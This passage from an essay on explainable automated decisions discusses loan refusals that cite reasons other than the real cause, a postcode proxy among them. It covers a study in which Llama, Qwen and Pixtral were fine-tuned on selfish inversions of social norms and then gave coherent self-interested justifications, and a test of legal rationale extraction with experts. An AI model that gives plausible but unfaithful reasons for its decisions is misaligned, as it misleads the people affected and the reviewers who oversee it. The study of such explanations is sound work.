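Suppose a lender refuses another applicant and cites his short credit history as the reason in its letter. The reason is true and relevant, and it supports a refusal. But the lender's model gives no weight to credit history and refused him because of his postcode.

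If the man later finds proof of an older account, the lender will correct his file, run the model again and still refuse him. Babic and colleagues could reply that the refusal no longer has a justification, so the lender must find another or approve him. That would help him only if somebody with authority held the lender to the reasons it gave, because otherwise the lender could keep giving new ones.

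If his history really is short, a reviewer who looks only for a justification might uphold the refusal. This is sensible if the lender requires two years of history from everyone and he has only one, because a new decision would have to be the same. It is much less sensible if the lender regularly approves people with equally short histories who live elsewhere. A reviewer could find this out by comparing decisions, without looking inside the model. But she would then be checking whether credit history made any difference, which she was supposed to avoid by looking only for a justification.

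Babic and colleagues concede in footnotes that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, however good the written reasons were, and that a misleading account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. A postcode that stands in for ethnicity could be as serious as a bribe, and nobody would find it by examining the letter's remarks about credit history.

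Part of the dispute is about wording. "We refused you because your credit history is short" is a false claim about cause in this case, but "A credit history as short as yours is a good enough reason to refuse a loan" may well be true. Babic and colleagues' argument supports a letter that uses the second wording and makes clear that it is not describing how the model decided. In practice, refusal letters describe causes, and both the EU right to an explanation and the US rules on credit refusals require them to do so accurately.

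The man needs a faithful reason to know what to challenge, but he might learn that his postcode led to the refusal and still not know whether a lender may use postcodes. The reviewer needs normative reasons to decide whether his challenge succeeds.

### Reasons that are coherent but bad

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows both the value and the danger of treating a model's reasons as testimony. The researchers gave extra training to three models, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. One version of each learned from rules about fairness and cheating from a public collection of social norms, and another learned from selfish opposites of those rules. The researchers then gave the models 100 invented dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal something, such as favouritism in hiring, and had them explain their choices.

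Two of the researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version of the model had produced them. After the selfish training, 85% of Llama's reasons appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, compared with about 20% before it. Each figure is based on only about 20 responses. Qwen changed less, and Pixtral's reasons were often incoherent. The training text contained self-interested reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the models repeated it. A reader could still detect the effect of the training from the reasons alone, but the study did not test whether those reasons led to the choices.

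An instruction to be honest and fair removed the effect. All the sampled reasons from the selfish version of Llama then appealed to moral principles. An organisation that deploys a model can therefore change the kind of reasons the model gives by adding a few words to its instructions, so an auditor would need to see those instructions.

A bad decision can come with a coherent explanation. In a separate test of 1,819 situations, a language model acting as judge classified 63.4% of the selfish Llama's answers as breaking the accepted norm but internally consistent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people can challenge a contradictory explanation more easily than a coherent one. They also cite research in which well-structured explanations made a model seem more authoritative whether or not it was correct.

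### A test with legal experts

In Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, the explanations had the opposite fault, because they appeared to be faithful but made little sense to a lawyer. The researchers trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Two programs then picked out the passages that lay behind each prediction:

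- *MaRC* hides as much of the text as it can while keeping the prediction the same, and looks for passages whose removal would change it.
- *ISR* tries several attribution methods, including LIME, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

One legal expert read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. The expert knew the outcomes and chose the passages that supported the Court's decisions. A second expert then assessed 30 sets of passages, one from each program and one from the first expert for each case. The second expert saw only the passages and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that there had been one.

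Nine of ISR's ten sets and seven of MaRC's failed on both counts. Many of the passages were fragments, such as "stated that, based", or stray dates and page references. The first expert mostly chose whole paragraphs that told the story in order. The expert's sets were sufficient far more often, even though they contained less text overall than MaRC's (3,959 tokens, or pieces of words, against 5,183).

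The fragments do seem to have affected the model's prediction. Removing the passages chosen by MaRC (which scored 0.78) and ISR (0.62) weakened the prediction more than removing passages picked at random (0.45). This evidence is not conclusive, because the methods ranked differently when the researchers removed text and retrained the model. The programs' settings may also partly explain the fragments, because they allowed ISR to choose passages of only five tokens. A program that had to choose whole sentences would probably have made more sense to the expert without being any more faithful.

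The researchers say they used only one expert and ten cases because the expert work cost thousands of euros. They also tried three language models from 2024 as cheaper judges. The best agreement with the expert was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.71.

The experiment measured whether a lawyer found the passages convincing, not whether they would help her catch a wrong decision. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers a mix of right and wrong decisions, with explanations for only some reviewers, and count both the errors each group caught and the correct decisions it reversed. Both counts are needed because an explanation that made reviewers suspicious of everything would lead them to catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions.

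### Explicit criteria and open-ended weighing

Decisions that follow explicit criteria are much easier to review. Suppose a clinical trial accepts adults under 70 whose kidney function is above 60 on a standard scale and who have not taken a certain drug in the past 30 days. Software rejects a patient because her last kidney test result was 55. The decision record could list each criterion with the value used and the document that value came from. It could also state any assumptions, such as that a test from two months ago is still valid, and the facts that would reverse the decision, such as a new result of 65.

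Her doctor could check this record in a few minutes and would know what evidence to look for. Nobody needs to know the weight of kidney function, because failing any one criterion is enough for rejection. If she had also taken the drug, the record would have to list both problems. Otherwise she might get a good result on a new kidney test and be rejected again, like the earlier applicant who had two warning flags when one was enough for refusal.

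Such a record is far harder to produce when a visa officer weighs an applicant's family ties, savings and study plan together. A stronger study plan might reverse the refusal if the applicant had more savings, but not if she also had a history of overstaying. Any list of facts that would change the result is accurate only if the other facts stay the same, so a complete list would have to cover every combination.

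An organisation can make more of its decisions reviewable by replacing some of the weighing with fixed criteria, but some people will then lose out because a rule doesn't suit their circumstances. If the trial's kidney cutoff is meant to ensure that patients can clear a drug safely, a patient with a result of 59 and no other health problems may be a better candidate than one with 61 and several. The record would show the first patient exactly why the software rejected her, but she could get the result changed only if a doctor had the power to make an exception.
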